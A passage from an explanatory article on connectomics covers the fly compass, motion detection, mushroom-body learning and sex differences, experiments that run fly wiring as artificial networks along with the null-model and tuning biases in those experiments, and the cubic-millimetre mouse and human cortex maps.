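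Other neurons move the patch. They receive a copy of it and send it back to the ring displaced by one step, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active than the other and pushes the patch in its direction. A faster turn produces a stronger push, so the ring adds up many small rotations into a heading.

The brain-and-cord map shows a likely source for part of the turning signal. GLNO neurons encode how fast the fly is rotating. Bates and colleagues found that they receive strong input, through one intermediate step, from a neuron that runs up from the nerve cord. That neuron receives input from cells that influence the wing-steering muscles. The compass could therefore start to update when the fly issues the command to turn, before its body has moved.

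The central complex also compares the heading with a goal direction. In the best-studied version of this circuit, the cells that promote right turns receive the heading pattern shifted one way round the ring, and those that promote left turns receive it shifted the other way. Both groups receive the goal pattern without a shift. The fly turns in the direction promoted by the group whose heading and goal patterns overlap more. The difference between the two groups is roughly proportional to the sine of the angle between heading and goal, so the steering signal fades as the heading nears the goal. Bates and colleagues traced PFL1, one of the cell types that make this comparison, to neurons that probably steer flight.

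The fly still has to learn how the compass lines up with its surroundings. Visual neurons connect all the way round the ring, and their synapses change with experience until a familiar view always brings the patch to the same place. A copy of the innate part would include the ring, the inhibition and the displaced connections. The visual synapse strengths in an adult's map would be of little use because they reflect places that one fly had seen.

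### A motion detector in every column

The optic lobes, the visual centres behind the eyes, contain 77,536 of FlyWire's neurons, more than half of the total. Berg and colleagues list only 249 types among the cells that lie wholly within them. The optic lobes have so few types because they repeat one circuit. Each of the roughly 800 facets of an eye feeds a column of cells, and neighbouring columns contain nearly the same cell types. Outside the optic lobes, a typical type has about two neurons on each side.

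A single column can't detect which way something is moving, because it receives light from only one direction. T4 cells detect the direction in which bright edges move, and T5 cells do the same for dark edges. Both combine signals from neighbouring columns that arrive at different speeds.

A T4 cell receives fast excitation from the column at its centre and slower inhibition from a column to one side, say the right. An edge moving left reaches the right-hand column first, so the inhibition has built up by the time the edge reaches the centre, and it cancels the excitation. An edge moving right reaches the centre before the right-hand column, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. Input from the column on the left strengthens this response.

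Nearly every column has four T4 cells and four T5 cells. Within each set of four, the branches point in four different directions, so the cells detect motion up, down, forwards and backwards. Eight cells in each of 800 columns make about 6,400 motion detectors per eye. The direction a cell detects depends on which way its branches grow and which cell types they contact. The fly builds these connections as a pupa, before it uses its adult eyes.

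The male has about 900 columns in each optic lobe and the FlyWire female about 800, but their cell types and connections closely match. A genome that specified one module and let the size of the eye determine the number of copies would produce this pattern. Convolutional networks save space in the same way by repeating pattern detectors.

### A learning device with random inputs

Flies use the mushroom body to learn which smells to approach or avoid. Its detailed wiring differs from fly to fly. About 130 neurons of 58 types carry odour signals into it, and each type is a channel with its own pattern of responses to smells. In the FlyWire connectome, these neurons connect to nearly 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each Kenyon cell receives input from only a few channels.

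Kenyon cells sample their input channels largely at random, although Dorkenwald and colleagues note that later work has found some departures from randomness. There are about 40 million ways to choose six channels out of 58. If every Kenyon cell drew six channels evenly at random, two flies with about 5,200 Kenyon cells each would share, on average, less than one set of inputs.

This arrangement suits a circuit that has to learn about unfamiliar smells. Different smells activate many of the same incoming channels, but a Kenyon cell fires only when several of its channels are active together, and one large inhibitory neuron reduces activity across the whole population. Each smell therefore activates a small set of Kenyon cells that overlaps little with the sets for other smells, which gives the fly a distinct label even for smells its ancestors never encountered.

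Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or retreats. Dopamine neurons supply the teaching signal. When a smell activates Kenyon cells at about the same time as dopamine arrives, their synapses onto the nearby output neurons weaken.

Bates and colleagues trace a pathway in which pain sensors in the legs send fibres directly to the brain, where they can excite dopamine neurons that act on an output neuron called MBON20. MBON20 inhibits DNp42, a neuron that makes the fly walk backwards from something harmful. If a smell comes with pain, its connection to MBON20 should weaken, so the smell no longer holds back the retreat. A smell that the fly has met in safety should keep exciting MBON20 and suppressing the retreat. These predictions are based on the wiring and the known plasticity rule, and the map alone can't confirm them.

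The circuit also adjusts its wiring to the number of Kenyon cells it has. FlyWire has about 2,590 Kenyon cells per side and the hemibrain has 1,917, and one type accounts for much of the difference. Schlegel and colleagues found that each cell of this type sampled an average of 5.7 to 5.9 channels in FlyWire and 8.8 in the hemibrain, while the balance of excitation and inhibition on each cell stayed similar. In their model, the number of channels that best separates smells was also lower in the brain with more cells. The extra cells may come from a poor diet, because protein starvation in larvae can increase the number of this type.

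The fly inherits the expansion from a few dozen channels to thousands of Kenyon cells, the sparse sampling of those channels, the shared inhibition, and the pathways that carry pain and food signals to dopamine neurons. These pathways are a physical example of the innate training signals that Marblestone emphasises. The inputs of a particular Kenyon cell are not inherited, so an engineer would gain nothing by copying them.

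### Male and female flies as a natural experiment

Comparing male and female flies links differences in their circuits to a known genetic cause. The sexes share most of their genes, but their cells process the RNA from two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, differently. The resulting proteins control many other genes. According to *Sexual Dimorphism in the Fly Brain* (Cachero, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2010), the male form of *fruitless*, acting in about 2,000 neurons, appeared both necessary and sufficient for many parts of male courtship.

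The connectomes show how these genes affect the wiring. The final comparison of the male and female brains lists 8,069 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in form between the sexes, 289 that occur only in males, and 71 that occur only in females. In the preprint, 89% of the male-only neurons in the central brain expressed *fruitless* or *doublesex*, compared with 61% of the neurons that differ in form and 6.4% of those that look the same.

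Most sex differences lie in higher centres, between the senses and the muscles. Male-only neurons make up 3.4% of the male's central brain but only 0.1% of the visual system. Cells called vpoEN, which respond to courtship song, have the same shape in both sexes but connect to different circuits. In females they excite neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating, while in males they connect to male-only P1 neurons, which promote courtship and aggression.

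Cachero, Mitletton and colleagues found that sex differences in the nerve cord develop in two ways. Some neurons die in females but survive in males. Others survive in both sexes but express different genes in each, including genes for surface proteins that help neurons find their partners.

Expression of the two genes does not fully predict which neurons differ between the sexes. More than 1,500 neurons that express them show no difference in form between males and females. These include neurons of the type LHPV6q1, which fire at different rates in the two sexes although their wiring appears the same. Some neurons that do differ between the sexes express neither gene, perhaps because the expression data are incomplete.

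Estimates of how many neurons differ in wiring between the sexes have also changed. The preprint gave about 18% of neurons in the male brain and 8% in the female, whereas MRC LMB reports 12% and 4%. These estimates depend on judgement as well as statistics. The preprint's test flagged about 72,000 connections between types that look the same in both sexes. Berg and colleagues reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often, attributed most of the apparent differences to tracing errors or inconsistent typing, and left these connections out of their estimate.

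Even by the larger estimate, most of the brain is the same in both sexes. Evolution gave males and females different responses to the same stimuli mainly by rerouting signals in a few clusters of neurons. Comparing animals with different instincts may therefore show where an instinct lies better than studying a single map.

### Local control of the legs

The brain could in principle choose every movement and leave the nerve cord to carry out its orders. Bates and colleagues tested how well the wiring fits that picture by estimating the influence of every neuron on every other. They modelled a steady signal, *s*, entering chosen neurons and solved for the activity, *r*, that results throughout the network:

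*r* = *Wr* + *s*.

Each entry in *W* is the share of a neuron's input synapses that come from a particular partner. The weights have no sign, so the result shows how closely two neurons are linked but not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

For most body parts, the strongest influence on the motor neurons came from sensors in the same part. When a leg moves, its sensors detect the movement and can adjust the next movement without waiting for signals from the brain. Weaker long-range connections coordinate these local loops.

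The levels could work together during landing. A looming surface activates DNp10, a neuron that runs from the brain to the nerve cord and can make the legs extend. Sensors in the legs connect to AN06B002, a neuron that runs the other way and inhibits DNp10. The circuit could therefore stop the extension when a foot touches the surface.

Some descending neurons have simple effects on behaviour. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* lists individual neurons or small groups that control turning, walking backwards and escape. But *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of a male nerve cord, found few direct connections from descending neurons to motor neurons, so circuits in the cord must turn most commands into muscle movements.

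The central complex and most of the mushroom body have comparatively little influence on motor neurons. Bates and colleagues conclude that these regions supervise some actions and are not needed for many others. They compare this to subsumption architecture, a robot design in which simple control modules run in parallel and higher ones can override them. If they are right, the fly's learning centres supervise leg control that already works without them. But the evidence is anatomical, and only 18% of the synapses in this map have identified cells on both sides.

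### One animal per map, and a small one

Each map comes from a single adult. The FlyWire female was seven days old, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and the male was five days old. Both had already walked, fed and smelled things, so a connection that recurs across maps could in principle come from experiences all laboratory flies share. All three recent maps used offspring of crosses between the same two laboratory strains, so the agreement between maps may overstate how alike wild flies are.

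To choose the fly for the brain-and-cord map, Bates and colleagues tested which way 1,095 females turned in a Y-shaped maze. They picked one that turned right 70% of the time, more often than 97% of the others.

Few fly brains have been mapped, so a quirk of one animal can be mistaken for a general feature. For example, a visual cell type with one neuron on each side of the female FlyWire brain was missing from the male's right optic lobe, which suggested a difference between the sexes. Berg and colleagues later found it in the male's left lobe, and they now rely on features that match on both sides of a brain.

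Cell type also determines much less of the wiring in a mammal's brain than in a fly's. The male fly has about 14 neurons per type on average, and 59% of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains have a single neuron on each side of the brain. Gene expression atlases of the mouse distinguish just over 5,000 types among about 70 million neurons, or roughly 14,000 neurons per type, although they don't yet divide types as finely as the fly maps do. Knowing which two types connect often identifies the individual neurons in a fly, but in a mouse it leaves thousands of candidates of each type, and position, chance or experience has to determine which of them connect.

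## Running the fly's wiring as an artificial network

Researchers can trace a circuit, such as the fly's compass, on a wiring map and infer what it should do. A harder test is to build a network with the same connections and run it. If the wiring contains useful priors, the network should behave sensibly before any training, or learn faster than a network with other connections. The first such models of the adult fly brain were built to predict what real neurons do. In 2026, several groups tried the same wiring on tasks that engineers had set.

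### From a map to a model

Each neuron in the connectome becomes a unit, and each connection becomes a weight whose size depends on the number of synapses. The sign of the weight depends on whether the transmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases, is excitatory or inhibitory. Software can usually predict a neuron's transmitter from how its synapses look in the microscope images.

The map doesn't show how easily a neuron fires, how strongly a single synapse acts, or how fast a cell responds. Modellers take these values from experiments on other neurons, guess them, or train them as they would train an ordinary network.

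### A whole brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did no training at all. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and gave every neuron the same electrical properties, which they took from earlier studies. Two equations describe each neuron:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / 20 ms

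d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is its input. When a partner neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them if the partner is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires and resets. The 0.275 is the only free parameter. By these equations, one spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at most, so it takes roughly 160 synapses delivering a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

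Shiu and colleagues tested their model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in 1 of 100 simulations.

They then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. Part of that accuracy comes from easy cases. They tested 106 of the predictions by using light to activate one cell type at a time in living flies and watching whether the proboscis lifted. The model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 of the 106 cell types made the proboscis lift, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92. The model's accuracy on the other predictions was 84%.

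Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had linked one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, with attraction to salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both results. The model did worse with inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until activated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

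### Training the visual system on motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) uses training to set the values missing from the connectome. Its model, flyvis, covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways and repeats the same circuit across 721 columns, which gives 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. All neurons of a type share a response speed and a resting voltage, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse. That leaves 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

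The researchers trained the network on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small second network turned the simulated neurons' activity into that estimate, but it received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model 50 times and compared the ten best versions with the results of 26 experimental studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified T4 and T5 as the motion detectors. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random parameters, the network still predicted the light and dark preferences correctly but predicted direction poorly. A network trained with only a list of which cell types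 connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted neural activity poorly.

Sparse wiring may explain why this worked. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each unit's activity from the connections and the task alone. When a network had 10% of all possible connections, the recovered activity correlated with the original at 0.85, compared with 0.38 when it had 80%. A sparse network has fewer ways to do a task, so training is more likely to find the original one.

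Even with the fly's wiring, training can produce the wrong mechanism. In one group among the 50 trained versions, a type of T4 cell that detects upward motion in the fly responded to downward motion instead. The average task error was 5.316 in this group and 5.297 in the group with the correct direction, so task error barely distinguished them.

### Using fly wiring for engineering tasks

A large trainable network can learn many tasks whatever its connections, so a high score doesn't show that the wiring helped. Researchers therefore repeat the test with a null wiring, a shuffled or rewired version of the connectome. A common method, degree-preserving rewiring, swaps the targets of two connections, so that A to B and C to D become A to D and C to B. After millions of such swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but almost entirely different partners.

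In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the FlyWire connectome to control a simulated fly's body. Training kept the synapse counts fixed and adjusted the layers that carried sensory signals in and motor commands out, along with a short list of numbers for each neuron. The network first learned to imitate an ordinary network that could already make the fly walk, then improved by trial and error. The table gives the error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

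| Controller | Walking straight, 2 cm/s | Sharpest turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equally strong | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network, no graph | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The rewired and random graphs had connections of equal strength, so the second row is the fairer comparison. There, the gap between fly wiring and rewiring in the sharpest turn is 2.6 degrees, down from 5.3 in the first row. The signs in the first row are also doubtful, because Jin and colleagues counted glutamate as excitatory, but it is inhibitory in some fly circuits, including the compass. FlyWire also leaves out the nerve cord, so the trained output layer had to do the cord's work. The controller needed more memory and more time per step than the ordinary network.

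A model of both brain and nerve cord has since controlled a simulated body with no training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 spiking neurons with the parameters of a published brain model. The network steered the body round obstacles to nearly every source of odour. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections, reached far fewer. The body reached almost none when the same leg commands were replayed with its senses switched off, so the original network was responding to smells as it moved. This is the most direct evidence that the wiring itself contains a working behaviour. However, the rewired network used the same parameters as the original and might have done better with parameters chosen for it.

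Cho, Kang and Kim chose tasks further removed from fly behavior. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), they took the male fly's connectome, which has 25.6 million connections, and trained a separate weight for each one. They kept only the pattern of which neurons connect, ignoring synapse counts and signs. One network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. After training on 3,584 addition problems, it answered 93% of unseen ones correctly, compared with 68% for rewired networks. Results varied a good deal across the four runs with fly wiring, and the weakest scored 79%.

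Another network learned to describe sensations on a fly's legs with a vocabulary of 100 words. In the test, it received two events in both possible orders and had to match each order to the right sentence. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The fly's wiring scored 62% and the rewired networks 44%, averaged over four ways of attaching the inputs and outputs. Cho and colleagues also tried 20 rewirings with one of these arrangements, and the best scored 59%, compared with 71% for the fly's wiring.

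The tasks are small for a network with 25.6 million weights, and the comparisons with ordinary networks are weak. In the language test, a fully connected network with the same number of weights scored 9%, below chance, so it probably failed to learn the task.

### What the null wiring changes

Rewiring alters many features at once. About 30% of connections in the fly's connectome are reciprocal, meaning that the two neurons connect directly to each other, compared with 0.5% in Cho and colleagues' rewired networks. Reciprocal connections may help a network retain information about the first event while it processes the second. If they account for the advantage, an engineer could add them to any network without needing a brain map.

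Most null models also ignore physical distance. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the FlyWire connectome and trained the connection strengths to classify images. On distinguishing circles from stars, the fly's wiring scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A graph with randomly chosen targets scored about 70%, while two random graphs with the fly's mix of long and short connections scored slightly lower than the fly's wiring. The order was the same for judging which of two colours had more dots.

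Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the amount of wiring it uses. However, one graph that scored higher had the same total length of wiring, in fewer and longer connections. They also tested only one graph of each kind, so some of the small differences could be due to chance. Long fibres take up space and use energy in a fly, but in software a long-range connection needs little or no more computation than a short one. To the extent that evolution shaped the wiring to save fibre, an engineer who copies it adopts a restriction that serves no purpose in a computer.

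Rewiring can also create shortcuts. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) studied simulated animals whose networks evolved to find food. In the fly's wiring, smell signals pass through several synapses before they reach the neurons that command movement. The usual nulls sent about a tenth of the smell neurons' output straight to those neurons, which is useful in a task that rewards quick reactions. Park built nulls that kept every connection leaving the sensory neurons or entering the motor ones and replaced about nine in ten of the rest. Using these nulls changed the result of the comparison.

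Comparisons also depend on the parameters from which training starts. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that flyvis seemed to learn faster than a random graph when both started from parameters trained on the fly's wiring, but not when both started from the same random values. An apparent difference in activity also disappeared when Dhiman used a degree-preserving null. These runs lasted only 5 or 10 training steps, so they show how such errors arise but are weak evidence about fully trained networks.

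### Tuning that favours the real wiring

Liu (2026) makes a broader objection in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* A modeller must choose values for everything the map leaves out, and often adjusts them until the network with the real wiring works. If the modeller then reuses those values for the null wiring, the null network runs on settings chosen for a different network.

Liu compares three procedures:

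- In shared tuning, the modeller keeps the settings at which the real wiring works and uses them for the null as well.
- In separate tuning, each wiring gets the settings that suit it best.
- In constrained tuning, each wiring also gets its own best settings, but only from the range that independent measurements of the animal allow.

Shared tuning tests whether settings chosen for one wiring also suit another. Separate tuning shows which wiring performs better when each has its best settings, though those settings may not occur in any fly. Constrained tuning comes closest to testing whether the wiring helps the animal.

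Two dice show why shared tuning is biased. Throw a red die and a blue one many times, and keep only the throws where the red die shows 5 or 6. The red die now averages 5.5 and the blue one 3.5, although the dice are identical. In the same way, if two wirings are equally good and a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real one scored well, the real one will look better. Liu gives an approximate formula for the size of the error:

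bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

σ measures how much scores vary between settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ grows as the modeller keeps a smaller share of the settings. For the dice, σ is 1.71, ρ is 0, and λ is 1.09 when a third of the throws are kept, which gives a bias of 1.86, compared with a true value of 2.

Liu also measured the bias by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with another of the same kind. Under shared tuning, the wiring labelled "real" scored higher on average in all six families of shuffles, by about 0.016 in a model of the mushroom body and up to 0.18 in a model of the compass.

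The next table shows how far the real wiring scored above or below its nulls in these two circuits. The mushroom-body score is the model's accuracy at remembering 60 smells, where 0.5 is chance. The compass score measures how well the model holds a heading in the dark.

| Wiring and its null | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine pathways, with reward and punishment mixed | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
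| Mushroom-body outputs, with Kenyon cells shuffled | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Compass, completely rewired | +0.72 | +0.61 | no suitable measurement |
| Compass, with inhibitory outputs shuffled | +0.42 | +0.13 | no suitable measurement |

Keeping reward and punishment signals on separate dopamine pathways helped under every procedure. The mixed version did not do clearly better at any of the 200 settings Liu tried. The ring layout of the compass also kept its advantage. The real circuit held a heading at 42% of 400 settings, while the rewired circuits held one at none. Liu cautions that this applies to models with a few parameters for the whole circuit. In another study, shuffled compass wiring could hold a heading after training had adjusted every neuron individually, but it did not form a ring.

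The mushroom-body outputs show how the result can reverse. Of the three main subtypes of Kenyon cell, α′β′ makes up 17.7% of the cells, and experiments suggest that it is the most easily excited. It should therefore make up more than 17.7% of the cells that respond to a smell. The real-wiring model learned poorly in that range and usually met Liu's criterion for learning only when the share was lower, so tuning it until it worked selected settings that the fly probably doesn't have. The share had almost no effect on the shuffled versions, because shuffling spreads each subtype's outputs across all the output neurons.

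A more exact estimate makes matters worse for the model. Imaging suggests that a typical smell activates about 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells, 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells:

177 + 275 + 174 = 626 active cells, of which 275, or 44%, are α′β′.

Around this value, the model with real wiring learned at only 1 of 120 settings, while the version with shuffled cells learned at 34% of them. Living flies learn smells with this wiring, so Liu attributes the failure to something missing from the model. Until a better model exists, neither the 0.09 advantage nor the 0.09 deficit is good evidence about the wiring.

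Liu also tested flyvis with a wiring that should do almost as well as the original. Reversing the direction of every connection across the columns rotates the whole network by 180 degrees, so it can compute the same motion, rotated. Liu calculated that its error can come within about 0.07 of the original's. Yet with the original's trained parameters, the rotated network did worse than one with scrambled connections in all 50 versions of flyvis. Ten times more retraining than Liu first allowed did not correct the ranking. A modeller who relied on this comparison would have rejected a wiring nearly as good as the fly's.

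### Simpler networks that do as well

For engineers, the comparison with ordinary networks matters more than the one with rewired flies. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, trained convolutional networks on the same motion task as flyvis. Compared with always answering "no movement", flyvis cut the error by 6%. A convolutional network with the same number of parameters cut it by 9%, and one with about a million parameters by 15%. Flyvis did worse than both even though it trained for far longer and some of the test clips had probably been in its training data.

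Flyvis's one possible advantage was that an attacker had to distort the image about twice as much to make it report the wrong direction as to fool the convolutional network of equal size. Larger convolutional networks mostly closed this gap. Dhawan also tested both kinds of network on visual illusions. Both reversed the direction they reported in some versions of an illusion that also fools flies, but neither reproduced the fly's response to a stationary pattern that appears to move.

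A study of newborns comes closer to testing innate wiring, though with a much coarser map. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) treats graphs of the connections between human brain regions as reservoirs, which are networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only a simple output layer. In adults, most of the reported advantage over rewired graphs came from which connections had the large weights, and the pattern of connections made a small but consistent difference. In newborns, the pattern made a large difference at every gestational age at birth that the study examined.

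They then built a small-world graph of the same size, with matching weights. Such a graph starts as a ring of units, each connected to its nearest neighbours, and a few connections are then redirected at random. Most connections stay local, and a few become long-range shortcuts. This graph performed as well as the newborn wiring or better. The newborn brain's structure is useful, but in this test a short rule with a few parameters provided all of its benefit. The genomic bottleneck would favour structure that such rules can produce.

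A single behaviour may also need very little of the map. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit of 148 neurons that other researchers had extracted from a simulation of fly walking. The circuit was enough to keep the simulated fly walking, but it failed when any one of its three interneurons, the cells between input and output, was removed. When they changed the task, the best circuit they found contained some different neurons.

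The features most likely to transfer to AI are therefore fairly simple. An engineer can separate reward from punishment signals, arrange heading cells in a ring or add two-way connections without copying the whole connectome, although maps were needed to show that flies have these features. The case for copying the exact pattern of connections rests largely on the advantages Jin and Cho reported. Both teams trained each graph separately, which avoids the most serious part of Liu's objection, but they gave every graph the same training settings and used null graphs that destroyed two-way connections along with the rest of the exact wiring. A null graph that kept those connections would show whether anything else in the fly's exact wiring helps.

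## What the cubic-millimetre maps of mouse and human cortex show

Complete connectomes exist for flies, but only fragments have been mapped in mammals. The two best known each cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex, one from the visual cortex of a mouse and the other from the temporal lobe of a woman. These maps should bear on the dispute between Byrnes and the evolutionary psychologists over whether the cortex contains innate wiring worth copying. However, both donors were adults, so each map mixes innate wiring with the effects of learning.

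### A mouse that watched films

The mouse map comes from the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) programme. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the neurons' activity before slicing the tissue, so the map combines wiring with responses from the same animal. They used mice whose excitatory neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active. They operated on 31 of these mice and chose one male, mainly for the quality of the surgery and the stained tissue.

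The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. Most of the videos were ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes. A microscope recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and in three neighbouring higher visual areas.

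When the mouse was 87 days old, the team preserved its brain. They then cut the block into sections over 12 days, with people watching in shifts around the clock to stop the machine if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Five electron microscopes imaged the sections for six months, and software found 524 million synapses in the images. Experts manually matched 15,439 neurons in these images to cells in the activity recordings, and automatic methods roughly doubled that number with about 90% accuracy.

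The map is much better on inputs than on outputs. Software traces dendrites, the branches that receive signals, well enough that 99% of the inputs it assigns to a neuron are correct. Axons, the branches that send signals, are thinner, and the software breaks them into pieces. By September 2024 proofreaders had checked the axons of 1,433 neurons, but some of these are still incomplete. The map identifies the receiving neuron for about three-quarters of the 1,412 output synapses of one carefully traced cell. The rest are on detached fragments.

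The genome could not have listed these connections. Naming one neuron among the roughly 100,000 in the block takes 17 bits:

524 million × 17 bits ≈ 8.9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

The mouse genome holds about 0.7 gigabytes, and the mapped block is only about a five-hundredth of the brain. Rules based on cell types are much shorter, but Bae and colleagues point out that the many mouse cells of a single type generally prefer different stimuli. They conclude that cortical mapping must go beyond rules based only on cell types, and that researchers need to record the same neurons they map.

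### A piece of human temporal lobe

The human sample came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach diseased tissue underneath. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues described its approximately 57,000 cells in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024). Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* breaks the total down into about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia (support cells) and 8,000 blood vessel cells.

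| | Mouse visual cortex | Human temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Male, 87 days old | Woman, 45 years old, with epilepsy |
| Cells | More than 200,000 | About 57,000 |
| Synapses found by software | 524 million | 150 million |
| Share of synapses missed | 11% | 11% of excitatory, 35% of inhibitory |
| Neurons with recorded activity | About 76,000 | None |
| Neurons proofread | 1,433 with checked axons | 104 |

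The human block has fewer neurons but more synapses per neuron, about 9,400 compared with about 4,000 in the larger part of the mouse block. It is a slab 0.17 millimetres thick that runs about 3 millimetres from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, so it includes all six layers. But because it is so thin, many axons leave it soon after they enter.

A neuron receives thousands of weak connections, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues also found rare axons that made up to 50 synapses on a single target cell. According to Labroots' *Human brain nanoscale resolution revealed*, strong connections are 0.092% of the total, yet a substantial proportion of neurons receive at least one. An axon is unlikely to make 50 synapses on one cell just because of where it happened to grow. But nobody recorded the activity of these cells, and the map can't show whether a connection was strong from birth or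 grew stronger over the donor's 45 years.

Other oddities are harder to interpret. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found a previously unrecognised class of neurons in the deep layers, whose dendrites point in particular directions. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes cells that wrap round themselves in knots and pairs of neurons that are almost mirror images of each other. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it. Samples from other people are needed to show which features are typical.

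### Inhibitory cells that choose their targets

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, tested neuroscientists' common assumption that cortical inhibition quietens whatever lies nearby. They mapped more than 70,000 inhibitory synapses in a study of 1,352 neurons spanning all the layers of the mouse block.

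Inhibitory cells differ in which part of a neuron they contact. Basket cells form synapses on or near the cell body, while Martinotti cells form them on more distant dendrites. Another group mainly targets other inhibitory cells, and so can reduce the inhibition of the neurons those cells contact. Inhibitory cells also target some types of excitatory neuron more than others. The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* reports that inhibitory cells from very different groups can preferentially target the same excitatory types, and so act on them in several ways. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) also found targeted inhibition in a separate analysis of the MICrONS data, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*.

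A genome could store preferences like these with little information, because a table of cell types can hold them. This makes them some of the better candidates for innate structure in the cortex, although an adult map can't prove they were there from the start.

The strength of inhibition is harder to fit in such a table. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024) used other mice to measure directly the strength of synapses from inhibitory cells that make the protein parvalbumin. Each cell most strongly inhibited the nearby pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) that strongly excited it and responded to similar images. Two pyramidal cells of the same type can therefore receive very different amounts of inhibition from the same neighbour.

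### Neurons that respond alike connect more often

Excitatory neurons also tend to connect to cells with similar responses, a pattern called like-to-like connectivity. Earlier mouse studies had found it, mostly within a single layer of the primary visual cortex. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS data to test it across layers and areas. They examined 148 neurons with hand-corrected axons and 4,811 of their synaptic partners.

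They used a digital twin, an artificial network trained to predict each recorded neuron's responses, to measure how similarly two neurons responded. They ran it on 250 new ten-second videos and calculated the correlation between the two neurons' predicted responses. Repeating the analysis with the mouse's recorded responses gave the same pattern.

Position could produce this pattern by itself. Neurons close together in the visual cortex often respond to the same part of the scene, and they are also more likely to touch. If axons simply formed synapses with whatever they met, an idea known as Peters' rule, connected cells would still tend to be alike. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's partners with two groups of unconnected cells:

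- Near misses had a dendrite within 5 micrometres of the neuron's axon but received no synapse from it.
- Same-region controls were in the same visual region, but their dendrites never came that close.

On average, the partners were most similar to the neuron, the near misses less similar, and the same-region controls least similar. This held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Axons therefore tend to grow near cells with similar responses and form synapses with the more similar of the cells they pass.

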